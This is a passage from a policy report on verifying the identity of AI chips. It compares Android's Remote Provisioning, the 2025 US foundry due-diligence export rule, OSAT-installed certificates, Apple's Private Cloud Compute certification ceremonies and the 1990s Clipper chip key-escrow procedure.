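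The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL*, the design document for RKP, gives phone makers two options. The preferred one is to collect the public key from every phone and upload it to the server. The maker can instead certify the keys itself if it first passes an audit of its factory's physical security, its CA and HSMs, and its incident procedures. Google relies on the phone maker in both cases. Google's 2026 white paper describes RKP as a "format translator" that turns manufacturers' claims into certificates without changing how secure they are. Independent auditors review Google's certificate servers, but even a perfectly run server will certify a laptop if the phone maker has listed it as a phone.

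In a later phase of the design, the supplier of the phone's main chip also records or certifies the public key at its own facilities, before the phone maker does so in its factory. If the server required both records to match, an attacker would need the cooperation of both companies, or a break-in at both, to create a false identity. In newer versions of RKP, the certificate can also show that the chip's manufacturer vouched for the key, so a service does not have to rely on the phone maker alone.

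This works for phones because the chip supplier and the phone maker are often separate companies, and Google can compare what they submit. With a TPU, Google would be checking its own claims, so the second record would have to come from another company, such as the contractor that ran final testing. That record would be a useful check on Google only if it reached the inspector without passing through Google.

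## The 2025 US foundry rule: contractors that vouch for chips to a government

Under the foundry due diligence rule, the US government already relies on chip contractors for some facts about the chips they make. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), took effect on January 16, 2025. It concerns export controls, not identity keys, but it is the closest legal precedent for foundry-held provisioning because it gives legal weight to a contractor's statement about a chip that another company designed.

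### Why the rule presumes that a chip is restricted

US export controls depend on how fast a chip is. The strictest class starts at a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This measure is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers is at the threshold, since 300 × 16 = 4,800. Slower chips can also qualify if their performance per unit of area is high enough.

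A foundry cannot easily work out how fast a finished chip will be, because performance can be hard to judge from the customer's design file and some contracts forbid the foundry to analyze that file. Under guidance from 2023, foundries had to look more closely at products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another firm build it into a more powerful package.

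The 2025 rule therefore starts from something the foundry always knows, which is the manufacturing process it used. If a foundry or a packaging and test contractor (OSAT) wants to export a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometer process or a more advanced one, it must presume that the chip is a restricted data center chip. The January 2025 text gives three ways to overcome the presumption:

| Who makes the statement | Condition | What the statement must say |
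|---|---|---|
| The chip's designer | BIS has approved the designer, or it qualifies as "authorized" | The chip's performance is below the limits |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo | The package has fewer transistors than the limit |
| The OSAT | BIS has approved the OSAT, which packages the chip | The package has fewer transistors than the limit |

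The transistor limit is 30 billion. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text gives no figure for 2028, presumably by mistake.)

Nobody has to count transistors one by one. The contractor multiplies the number that the process can fit into a square millimeter by the area of the die, then adds up the advanced logic dies in the package:

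*N = ρ₁A₁ + ρ₂A₂ + …*

If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimeter, a 250-square-millimeter die counts as 25 billion transistors and passes, but a package with two such dies counts as 50 billion and fails. Few designs fill all the available space, so the estimate can be well above the true count, and a chip that passes is safely under the limit. In close cases, the contractor can use standard software to estimate the count from the design file.

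This statement is much easier to make than one about an identity key. All chips of one design have the same number of transistors, so a packager needs to calculate it only once per product. To vouch for keys, it would have to make a separate statement about every chip.

### Large developers vouch for themselves

The rule does little to check a company like Google. Its parent, Alphabet, is on the original list of 33 approved designers, as are Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell. If one of them designs a chip below the performance limits, the designer's own datasheet is enough to show this. The rule lists TPUs as a kind of chip the restricted class covers, and if a TPU exceeds the limits, no exemption applies for its packager to attest to. The contractors' statements matter mainly for lesser-known designers.

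Foundries must tell BIS every quarter how many restricted chips they sold to each "authorized" designer, with the product names. An authorized designer is one that BIS has not yet approved but that has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries and agrees to supply the information. Foundries do not have to report sales to approved designers. Under this rule, BIS therefore receives sales figures for an authorized start-up in Taipei but not for Google's TPUs. BIS reserves the right to impose reporting on approved companies if it has security concerns about them.

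The list of approved OSATs had 24 companies in January 2025, including TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung. A company that applies to join must agree to keep records and let US officials inspect its sites, and BIS can withdraw its approval. A packager that lies for a customer therefore risks its own business, which is some reason to trust what it says.

BIS sometimes requires more than a contractor's assurance. For some chip exports to China, an independent third party must test the product's performance in the United States (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The exporter must also state how many units it has shipped in the United States (Federal Register, 2026), but it supplies that figure itself.

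### Changes in 2026

The foundry rule was still in effect in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update*. It is less clear how strictly the government was applying it. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that a House member called in August for the rule to be enforced, and BIS does not appear to have announced any penalty under it.

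The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that date, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied, and only for 180 days.

A larger change came on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where advanced AI chips need a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they or their parent companies are. A trusted packager's statement is therefore no longer enough for some customers. 이 (2026), in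 *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported that BIS had sharply cut back the approved-OSAT route to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries.

The contractors seem to take the rule seriously. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers within days (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). If so, it was willing to give up sales, at least temporarily, to avoid breaking US law.

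The November rule also creates a new record that could include TPUs. It requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts chips going to US-headquartered companies if the exporter files reports. Google's shipments to its own data centers in Singapore could fall under this exemption. But the rule, like the Chip Security Act, would not cover chips that never go abroad.

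### What a foundry and a packager can count

A contractor's production records could show whether a developer's register of chips is complete. The foundry knows how many wafers it printed from a set of masks and how many dies fit on each. Whoever runs the wafer test knows how many dies worked. The OSAT knows how many dies it received, how many finished chips passed final test and how many it scrapped.

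An inspector could compare these numbers with the developer's certificates to look for keys without chips or chips missing from the register. The foundry's wafer count also limits how far an OSAT could misstate its own figures, because the OSAT cannot ship more working chips than it had dies.

But matching totals do not prove that the register is accurate. If a developer left 100 real chips out of its register and added 100 keys that exist only on ordinary computers, the totals would still agree. They would also agree if someone had copied the keys of registered chips, since each copy shares a certificate with a real chip. To catch the swap, the inspector would need the OSAT to record each chip's serial number and public key at final test and send her the list, though the list would not expose copied keys.

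Production counts also have to cover every supplier. Partners such as Broadcom order TPU parts on Google's behalf, and Google reportedly plans to use a second foundry and a second packaging firm. An auditor who looked only at TSMC's sales to Google could miss chips that Broadcom ordered. She would do better to ask for a count of all wafers printed from the relevant masks, whoever paid for them.

### How independent the contractors are

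A foundry may know little about its real customer. Huawei, for example, allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. TSMC could have counted those chips accurately and still had the wrong name on the order.

This is less of a problem with TPUs, since Google does not hide that it designs them. An inspector would worry more about whether the contractors would give her figures that could embarrass a major customer. TSMC is in a fairly strong position to provide them because few of its customers could easily take their business elsewhere. CSIS puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips at over 90% as of 2023. An OSAT that competes with several others for the same orders has more reason to please the customer.

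Contracts are another obstacle, because the agreements that can keep a foundry from analyzing a design file could also treat production volumes as confidential. Competitors could infer a company's plans from those volumes. An inspector would need the developer's consent or a law that overrides the contract. The foundry rule is such a law where it requires quarterly reports, and BIS could extend that requirement to approved designers without creating a new system.

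BIS can apply its rules to chips TSMC makes in Taiwan because the factories depend on US technology, but other governments don't have that power over the company. BIS keeps companies headquartered in China off its approved lists because they could be pressured to give foundries false information. China could make the same argument about a Taiwanese company that depends on US tools. TSMC's assurances alone would probably not satisfy both sides in an agreement between the United States and China. A war over Taiwan could also cut off access to the factories and their records.

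### Certificates from outside, fused by the OSAT

Neither TSMC nor its packaging partners appear to act as a public certificate authority (CA) for customers' chips. The closest arrangement is a proposal by Tom Katsioulas of Archon Design Solutions, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*. Each company that handles a chip would issue a certificate that refers to the previous one, starting with the foundry's certificate for the wafer. But the foundry would issue that certificate under the designer's root, so a developer that controlled the root could appoint a false "foundry" and certify wafers that never existed.

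In a process that Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) of Intel describe, the OSAT installs certificates that an outside CA has signed:

1. During wafer test, the chip generates a key pair from its physical differences or its own random number generator. The OSAT reads out the public key.
2. The public key and the chip's identifier go into a signed list, the manifest, which the OSAT sends to a separate Certificate Generation Facility.
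3. The facility turns each entry into a certificate request and sends it to a CA, which signs an endorsement certificate.
4. The certificates go back to the OSAT, which burns them into the chips' fuses or writes them to memory.
5. The factory physically disables read and write access to the certificate's storage, though the chip's firmware can still use the certificate.

The facility handles no manufacturing secrets, and a certificate contains none, so the OSAT can install the certificate without learning anything it could use to imitate the chip. This does not hold if manufacturers instead have key pairs generated elsewhere, for example at Intel's own key facility, and inject them. Chowdhury and colleagues describe this method as cheaper and more flexible.

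The process separates signing from manufacturing but does not by itself make the certificates independent of the developer. The developer, as the customer, can supply the CA and so keep control of certification. Even when the facility uses its own CA, the public keys can come from the developer instead of the OSAT. The facility never handles the chips, and the description includes no step in which a chip proves that it holds the private key, as a Caliptra chip does when it signs its certificate request. Whoever controls the manifest's signing key could therefore add a public key that belongs to some other device, such as a laptop.

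The same process could be more useful to an inspector if the OSAT signed the manifest with its own key and sent it directly to an outside CA. The developer would then need the OSAT's help to add a nonexistent chip. The manifest would also give the inspector a chip-by-chip record, which a production count does not provide.

The OSAT would still have to be honest and protect its equipment. Radical Notion's *CWE-1297*, a copy of an entry in a public catalog of security weaknesses, explains that chips arrive at the OSAT with many test and debugging modes open, so the chipmaker has to trust the OSAT to some extent. That is one reason to put sealed equipment or a locked room on the OSAT's premises.

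### A $2 chip that would have cost $5

In 2020, the German chipmaker Infineon looked into having a subcontractor do final programming and testing in secure, isolated rooms. Erik Wood, a senior director at Infineon, told the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering that this would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one (*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*). The subcontractor charged much more for such a room and its machines, and Infineon would have had to commit to a minimum quantity and keep the room fully used.

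Infineon's extra cost was $3 per chip, or 150% of the original price. That percentage does not apply to AI accelerators, because the cost of a secure room depends on its space, machines and working hours, not on the value of the chips inside. If a secure room adds $20 million a year to a developer's costs and handles 200,000 AI chips in that time, it adds $100 per chip. That is far more than Infineon's $3, but only 1% of the cost of a chip that takes $10,000 to make.

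The true figure could be higher, because testing an AI chip can take much longer than testing a microcontroller. A developer that orders chips in bursts would also pay for idle time, and it would need a room at each contractor that runs final tests. Google already uses such a room for Titan, though, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a TPU.

Infineon chose not to use the rooms and instead installs a key in each chip at its own factory, so that a customer can later confirm the chip is genuine. The customer gets a certificate token online that lets it take control of the chip's security, and the process checks the chip's memory for unexpected content. This protects a buyer who trusts Infineon but worries about what happened to the chip in transit.

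## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: an outside observer at the developer's certification

As far as is publicly known, Google certifies its Titan chips with no outsider present. Apple also certifies its own AI servers, but says an outside observer monitors the process. The servers run Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple designs the chips in the original PCC servers, hires a foundry to make them, and operates the servers. PCC is therefore developer-held, like Google's Private AI Compute.

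Apple promises that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, can see the data in a request. Before a phone sends anything, it checks the server's hardware by confirming that Apple has certified the server's key, and it checks the software by confirming that it is on a public list. Apple has given outsiders far more evidence about the software than about the hardware.

### From the Secure Enclave to the certificate

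The keys in a PCC server come from the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of Apple's chips that stores secrets and uses them without revealing them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the system, and Apple's general security documentation together give this sequence:

1. While the chip is being made, its Secure Enclave draws a random number and burns it into the fuses. Apple calls this number the UID, and it does the job of a unique device secret (UDS).
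2. In Apple devices generally, the Secure Enclave also generates a Silicon Identity Key. Apple collects the public key at the factory and issues a first certificate for it.
3. Apple lists the components of each server and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
4. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams inspect it again and compare data from independent sources. A "third-party observer not affiliated with Apple" monitors this work.
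5. Apple issues a certificate for keys derived from the UID.

The UID is generated on the chip. According to Apple, the software that writes it runs entirely inside the Secure Enclave, so neither Apple nor its suppliers can see the number. An observer at the data center cannot confirm this, because the UID was written months earlier inside a chip that Apple designed.

The images help Apple notice if someone swapped or added a component on the way to the data center. They are less useful for checking whether Apple itself tampered with the hardware, because Apple makes the original images. They also would not reveal a change to the circuits inside a chip.

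### The signing ceremony

Apple calls the last step a ceremony, and one ceremony can cover thousands of servers. Apple describes it in the *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an audit by the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY). Members of three separate Apple teams must take part, and they first confirm that they have an approved version of the software toolkit that automates the work. The toolkit runs five checks on each server, and only a server that passes all five gets a certificate from Apple's offline certificate authority (CA).

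The process is meant to show that the server has an unbroken chain of custody, contains genuine Apple silicon and has the right configuration. The toolkit also compares the server's software with the public list. Anyone checking the toolkit can rerun one check on one server, or have the toolkit print the addresses of the databases it consulted and repeat the queries by hand.

The most useful control for an outsider confirms that the hardware security modules (HSMs) have issued no certificates outside a ceremony. Apple does not explain how it works, but a counter would be one way. Suppose an HSM had signed 12,000 certificates by the end of the last ceremony. If the counter still reads 12,000 at the start of the next one, and 15,000 after 3,000 servers have passed, nobody has used that HSM to certify an extra key.

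An observer who saw both readings could rule out one kind of false identity, in which Apple certifies a key that is in no server, but only if she also knew that no other HSM held the same signing key. CAs usually keep backups of their signing keys, so she would have to be present when Apple created the key and follow every copy from then on.

The observer would also miss any server that Apple never brought to a ceremony. This hardly matters for PCC, because phones send nothing to a server without a certificate, but it would matter a great deal for usage reports, because an uncertified TPU can still train a model.

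PCC also prevents anyone from steering a chosen person's data to a false server. An outside company's relay hides each user's internet address, and the system that distributes requests has no information about who sent them. A single false server among thousands would therefore receive a small and fairly random share of requests. AI chips would lack this defense, because a developer hiding chips could choose exactly which chip each false identity concealed.

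### Who the observer is, and whether it can say no

In its 2024 post, Apple does not name the observer or describe in detail what the observer sees. It also does not say whether the observer signs or publishes anything, or whether the observer can stop a certificate from being issued.

The audit reports suggest that the outside observer has no formal veto. Both the 2026 report and EY's *2025 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), which covers the year to July 2025, describe a quorum of three Apple teams and mention no outside observer. If those three teams are enough to issue a certificate, the observer could object or refuse to return, but the ceremony could continue. EY may be the observer, since auditors often watch the procedures they audit, but neither Apple nor EY says so in these reports.

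EY's opinion is at least public and signed. It concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 1, 2025, to April 30, 2026, giving "reasonable assurance" that Apple had met its commitments. That is more than Google has published about provisioning Titan or TPU keys. But the audit has several limits that would matter to an inspector:

- **Who can use it.** EY wrote the report for Apple, members of Apple's security research program and certain business customers. Other readers must agree not to rely on it.
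- **Buildings.** Some PCC servers are in data centers run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC. EY did not examine those companies' physical security. Apple reviews their audit reports once a year.
- **The chip itself.** EY warns that controls can fail because of weaknesses that a component's manufacturer or developer designed into it. In the original PCC servers, Apple is the developer of the main chip.
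- **Timing.** Apple issues a report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months. EY signed the latest about eight weeks after the period ended, but took six months with the one for the year to July 2025. An inspector could learn of a false certificate long after the chip had done its work.

### A public list of software

The transparency log is a list of every software release that PCC servers may run. Apple can add to the list but cannot remove or change an entry without detection. Each entry contains measurements, which are hashes of the software.

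A common way to build such a log is a hash tree. Suppose it has four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The log's operator combines them in pairs with a one-way function *H* and signs the result:

*root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))*

To show a phone that *c* is on the list, the operator sends it *d* and *H(a, b)*. The phone computes the root from *c* and these two values, then compares it with the signed one. Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the list can hold, so a list of a million entries needs only 20 hashes. If the operator later altered *a*, the root would change, and anyone who had kept the old root could expose the alteration.

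A server's attestation to the phone includes measurements of its software. The phone encrypts the request's key only for servers whose measurements match an entry in the log, so a server running unlisted software may receive the encrypted request but cannot read it.

The operator could still try to show one log to most people and another to a chosen victim. Outside witnesses can make this harder by signing each root they see, so that a phone can reject any root that lacks their signatures. In the Hacker News discussion *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the user kfreds asked Apple to add such signatures.

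Apple also publishes the software itself, so researchers can examine it and confirm that its hash matches the log. In 2024 it promised to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates were already available. A phone could therefore trust a release for weeks before outsiders could inspect it.

This openness has helped outsiders test PCC's code. A researcher named Drinor received $150,000 for finding a flaw in it that involved access to files outside a permitted folder, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Outsiders have much less opportunity to test the hardware. An expert quoted in Dark Reading's *Apple AI moves will impact future chip cloud security plans* noted that anyone can buy Intel chips and look for ways to attack them, but not Apple's servers. Outsiders can't buy most TPUs either.

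### Listed software on a false server

The log provides no evidence that a server is real. As with Caliptra, an ordinary computer with a falsely certified key could report the hash of any listed release, then run a different program and copy the user's data.

Even if the server is genuine, a matching hash identifies a program without showing what the program does. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), a paper on whether PCC can prove that Apple does not train models on users' images, draws this distinction. It also says the log makes it harder for Apple to replace a release unnoticed.

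A similar log for AI chips could give an inspector the list of approved firmware she needs to check usage reports. It would help less with location checks, because the main risk there is a copied or invented key.

### Google's servers, with four companies involved

On June 8, 2026, Apple announced that it would also run PCC on Google Cloud, on servers that contain none of its own chips. Each company has a different part in identifying those servers:

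| Company | What it supplies | What it certifies or controls |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Main processor, which isolates the software handling user data | Certificates for its processors |
| Nvidia | Blackwell processors, which run the AI model | Certificates for its AI processors |
| Google | Titan chip, data center and day-to-day operation | Titan's identity, through its own provisioning process |
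| Apple | PCC software | Approval of all PCC software and the ledger of servers in the fleet |

Intel signs and distributes a certificate for each processor's or server's unique key. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google and Apple developed open-source software for the host machine, the layer beneath the isolated environment, so that outsiders can inspect it.

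No single company here holds all three powers over a chip's identity: certifying it, listing it and running it. This is an improvement on having a developer do all three for its own chips. Google operates the servers, but it cannot sign Intel's certificates or add a machine to Apple's ledger. It would need more than its own certificate authority to pass off a false server to Apple.

Users who distrust Apple gain less, because Apple decides which software is acceptable and which servers are on the ledger, and also writes the phone software that performs the checks. An inspector of AI chips would need to run her own checking software and would want someone other than the developer to keep the ledger. Apple's June announcement does not mention an outside observer for the Google Cloud servers, and EY's latest audit period ended before Apple announced them.

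### Whether two companies' certificates are better than one

Apple requires two independent vendors to vouch for the most sensitive components, which makes a false identity harder to create, provided that both vouch for the same machine. If each vendor's certification has a 1% chance of having failed, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that two particular vendors have both failed is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

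Adding vendors helps when an attacker has to defeat all of them, but it weakens a system when defeating one is enough. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* notes that the Google Cloud version adds independent hardware roots but requires users to trust more firmware, vendors and supply chains. If a flaw in any one of three vendors' products is enough to leak data, and each has a 1% chance of such a flaw, the total risk is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

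Two certificates can also be genuine but belong to different machines. An operator could combine a signature from an Intel processor in one server with one from a security chip in another. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses a similar problem, that ordinary attestation does not show customers which physical platform is running their software. Its proposed system compares measurements from two sources to establish that both come from the same chassis, but it still relies on the cloud provider to issue certificates honestly.

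The same problem would arise with a TPU and its AMD host processor. A second company's certificate would help an inspector only if that company had vouched for the TPU itself, or if the hardware tied the two chips together in a way the developer could not imitate.

flyingpenguin's blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects to the Google Cloud version on other grounds. It criticizes Apple for repeating its old privacy promise after leaving its own Secure Enclave out of the servers. It also argues that outsiders cannot confirm that the published source code matches the running software, because they cannot build an identical program from that code. The second complaint is fair as far as source code goes, but researchers can still examine the finished programs, which Apple has promised to publish.

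### An observer chosen and paid by the developer

Apple says it "commissioned" the audits. It has not said who pays the observer, but presumably Apple does. An observer that depends on Apple for future work has a reason to overlook small problems and avoid public disputes.

Commenters argued about this in djoldman's *Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*, a 2024 Hacker News thread. One compared Apple to a carmaker that picks its own safety inspectors. Another, abalone, replied that Apple's own units do most of the certification, and that the process is meant to stop rogue employees, hackers and supply-chain tampering and was never meant to offer much protection against Apple itself. The comments are anonymous, but the reply is consistent with the published quorum of three Apple teams. Apple's formal answer is limited to the auditors' professional standards, which require EY to be independent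 of the company it examines.

That may be enough for a phone owner who mostly trusts Apple, but it would not be enough for a government that suspects a developer of hiding AI chips. The GSMA's audits of SIM card factories are a better model in one respect, because the GSMA selects the auditors and the factory pays the GSMA. A government or international body could choose the observer for AI chips in the same way and publish the observer's findings.

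The observer could also hold part of the signing key. Apple does not propose this, but the mathematics is simple. The developer holds a secret *d₁*, the observer holds *d₂*, and the CA's private key is *d = d₁ + d₂*. Each publishes its own secret multiplied by *G*, and anyone can add the results to get the CA's public key:

*Q = d₁·G + d₂·G = d·G*

Known methods let the developer and the observer produce a signature together without either revealing its share of the signing key. Neither could then certify a chip alone, even in secret.

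The observer's workload seems manageable. If a developer needed certificates for 200,000 chips a year and each ceremony covered 4,000, the observer would attend 50 ceremonies, or about one a week. It would be harder to give the observer enough access to the hardware to know what it was signing. The developer's software could fool an observer who saw only a screen of passed checks.

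## The Clipper chip: keys programmed under two government agencies

Apple's outside observer watches the company certify its servers but has no known power to stop it. In the 1990s the US government set up a stricter arrangement for the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls. Two federal agencies supplied the random numbers behind each chip's secret key, and officers from both had to be in the room when a contractor programmed the chip. This is a close precedent for having an independent authority install identity keys, although the agencies' purpose was to let investigators decrypt calls, not to prove each chip's identity.

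The government announced Clipper on April 16, 1993, as a voluntary standard. VLSI Technology fabricated the silicon, and a second contractor, Mykotronx, programmed the chips. Each chip had a serial number and its own 80-bit secret key, called the unit key. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key, and each chip sent a copy of that key encrypted with its own unit key. Investigators who tapped the line and had the unit key could recover the temporary key and listen.

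### In the vault at Mykotronx

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who later reviewed the system for the government, described the original plan within a week of the announcement. According to Denning (1993), in *The Clipper Chip*, an agent from each of two agencies would enter a vault at Mykotronx and type a secret 80-bit seed into a laptop. The laptop would pad a chip's serial number in three different ways to get *N₁*, *N₂* and *N₃*, then scramble each one with the two seeds, *S₁* and *S₂*:

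*Rᵢ = E(S₁, D(S₂, E(S₁, Nᵢ)))*

*E(k, x)* encrypts *x* with the key *k*, and *D(k, x)* runs the encryption backwards. The three results contain 192 bits. The first 80 become *U₁*, the next 80 become *U₂*, and the laptop discards the rest. The unit key is

*U = U₁ ⊕ U₂*.

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 where the bits of two numbers differ and 0 where they match. One agent would leave with a disk of *U₁* values and the other with a disk of *U₂* values. A third disk, with the complete unit keys, would go to the programming equipment. A session would cover about 300 chips, after which the staff would discard all the data left in the vault and might destroy the laptop.

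Anyone who obtained both seeds could repeat this calculation for every chip in the session. Steven Bellovin, a researcher at AT&T, and several others asked Denning about this danger, and Bellovin (1994) circulated her reply in *a bit more information on key escrow*. She said that stolen seeds would not be enough, because the working system also used characters that the officers typed during the session. She added that the method of combining these inputs was classified. That secrecy is weaker protection, because it lasts only until someone leaks the method.

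By then the government had chosen the two agencies. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that sets technical standards for the government. The other was the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division. Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, described the procedure as of June 1994:

1. Each agency generated a random seed on its own premises. Its officers took the seed to the vault on a floppy disk in a numbered, tamper-evident package.
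2. Officers from both agencies loaded the seeds into a workstation and typed in arbitrary characters.
3. The workstation generated a unit key *U* and a first part *U₁* for each chip, then computed the second part, *U₂ = U ⊕ U₁*.
4. A Mykotronx employee ran the device that wrote the unit key and serial number into the chip.
5. The workstation encrypted the two parts and wrote them to separate sets of disks. Decrypting either part required numbers from both agencies, so an agency could not read even its own part alone.
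6. The officers erased the key data from the workstation, locked its hard disk in a safe and took the disks back to their agencies.

If an officer had to leave the vault during a session, everyone had to leave, and reopening the door required an officer from each agency.

These rules protected the keys well against one dishonest officer, but the workstation had every complete unit key in its memory during the session. The officers could watch each other but not what the software was doing. NIST acknowledged in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that the chip's original design had not provided for control by two parties. A chip that let each agency write in its own part and combined the two internally would have avoided the problem. NIST changed the standard to require that each part be "independently generated",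 but the June 1994 procedure does not seem to fit that wording, since one workstation generated both parts.

Programming the chips was fairly fast and cheap. The equipment could program about 120 chips an hour, so 200,000 chips would have taken about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks. According to Crypto Museum, an unprogrammed chip initially cost $16 and a programmed one $26. The $10 difference would be 0.1% of the cost of a $10,000 AI chip, though prices have risen since the 1990s.

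### Why one part reveals nothing

Suppose that a unit key has only four bits, *U* = 1011, and that the first part is a random number, *U₁* = 0110. The second part is then

*U₂* = 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101,

and combining the parts gives back the key:

0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011.

Someone who has only *U₁* = 0110 knows nothing about *U*, because each of the 16 possible second parts gives a different key, and all 16 are equally likely. For example, a second part of 0000 would give the key 0110, and 1111 would give 1001.

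Cutting the key in half would be much less secure than splitting it with XOR. An agency with 40 of the 80 bits would have to try only 2⁴⁰ possibilities (about a trillion) to find the rest, compared with 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) if it held an XOR share.

This guarantee is absolute only if the parts are truly random. In Denning's 1993 plan, both parts came from the same two seeds, so an agent who knew one seed and one part could test guesses for the other seed. But that seed also had 2⁸⁰ possible values, far too many to try.

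Splitting a key is also less useful if someone later has to reassemble it. To decrypt a call, officers from both agencies took their disks to the investigators, whose computer combined the parts and held the complete unit key. In 1994 an investigator had to delete the key by hand when the wiretap order expired. A certificate authority (CA) whose signing key is split between a developer and an observer avoids this weakness, because the two can sign without ever assembling the key.

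### Two agencies, one executive branch

The two agencies were independent of the contractors, but not of the government that wanted to listen to the calls. In 1993 Denning wrote that one or both agents might come from outside the government. Jo Ann Harris, head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, called the two agencies "independent entities" in her Senate testimony (*Statement of Jo Ann Harris*, 1994), but said the administration had looked within the executive branch to get the system running.

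Their other duties made them even less independent. NIST issued the standard and managed the whole program, and Denning's coauthor Miles Smid was the program manager. The Justice Department sponsored the system, set the rules for releasing keys and was responsible for checking that investigators followed them. Justice and the FBI, one of its agencies, also held the two halves of the family key, a secret shared by all the chips. Investigators needed this key to read a chip's serial number from a call.

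Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, thought Clipper's legal basis was weaker than its technical safeguards. He pointed out in *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996) that Congress had never authorized the system, so the executive branch could change the rules at any time, perhaps without telling the public. The rules also gave people no rights if an agency released a key improperly. Clipper's agents did not fit the normal meaning of an escrow agent, which the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes as a disinterested party with legal duties and liability for mistakes.

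For AI chips, the authority mainly has to be independent of the developer. NIST would be more independent of Google than it was of the Justice Department. But a foreign government that doubted reports from American AI chips would get little reassurance from a rule that officers from two US agencies must both be present. The rule would reassure it more if one of the officers worked for a different government.

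### Why the program failed

The government hoped that its own large purchases would make Clipper the standard for everyone, but the product barely sold. By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 secure phone units in the line that used Clipper, and some of those did not contain the chip. Most buyers of the Clipper-only model were government customers.

Opposition was strong from the start. NIST received comments from 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals, nearly all of them against the standard. The comments were not a representative sample, because EFF had collected and forwarded 225 of the 298. Eight industry organizations expected the standard to make American products less competitive abroad, and NIST (1994) conceded to a Senate subcommittee that some foreign customers might "steer clear" of a product that the United States kept access to.

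The secret design made matters worse. The government classified the encryption method so that nobody could build compatible devices without the access feature. Five outside experts reviewed the technology and reported no significant risk of a hidden weakness in the method, but the public could not verify their finding. In 1994 another AT&T researcher published a flaw that could let users evade the government's access, although it did not expose their calls to anyone else.

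None of this shows that programming keys under two agencies was unworkable. Capstone, a related chip that used the same agencies, did better. The Defense Department adopted it for a messaging network that it expected to reach up to 2 million users. But the department, unlike the public, had little reason to fear that the government would read its messages.

### An identity key needs no spare copy

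Clipper's agencies kept material that could reconstruct every unit key because investigators might need any of them. An authority that certifies identity, however, needs only the chip's public key and good evidence that the key came from that chip.

Froomkin made a similar distinction in 1996, arguing that depositing copies of signature keys would be "a very bad idea" because an owner could then plausibly blame a forger for any signature. A company also doesn't need a copy, since it can revoke a lost key and authorize a new one. The Clinton administration agreed and excluded signature keys from its later escrow proposals. If an AI chip's identity key failed, an authority could likewise inspect the chip and certify a new key.

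However, Clipper's method had one advantage over on-chip generation, which was that the officers knew where each key came from, because the workstation generated it and the equipment wrote it into the chip. If chips generated their own keys, officers at a test contractor (OSAT) could watch each chip go into the tester and take home separate lists of the public keys. The lists would need no safes or encryption because they would contain no secrets. But the officers could not see a key leave the chip, so they would have to trust or control the tester to know where the listed keys came from.

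It would also matter whether the authority could acquire other powers later. In 1996 the administration released a draft plan that seemed, according to the National Research Council, to call for a single system for both authentication and key escrow. Generating identity keys on the AI chips themselves would make it harder to expand the authority's role in this way, because the authority would have no private identity keys to hand over.

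### Clipper in the dispute over AI chips

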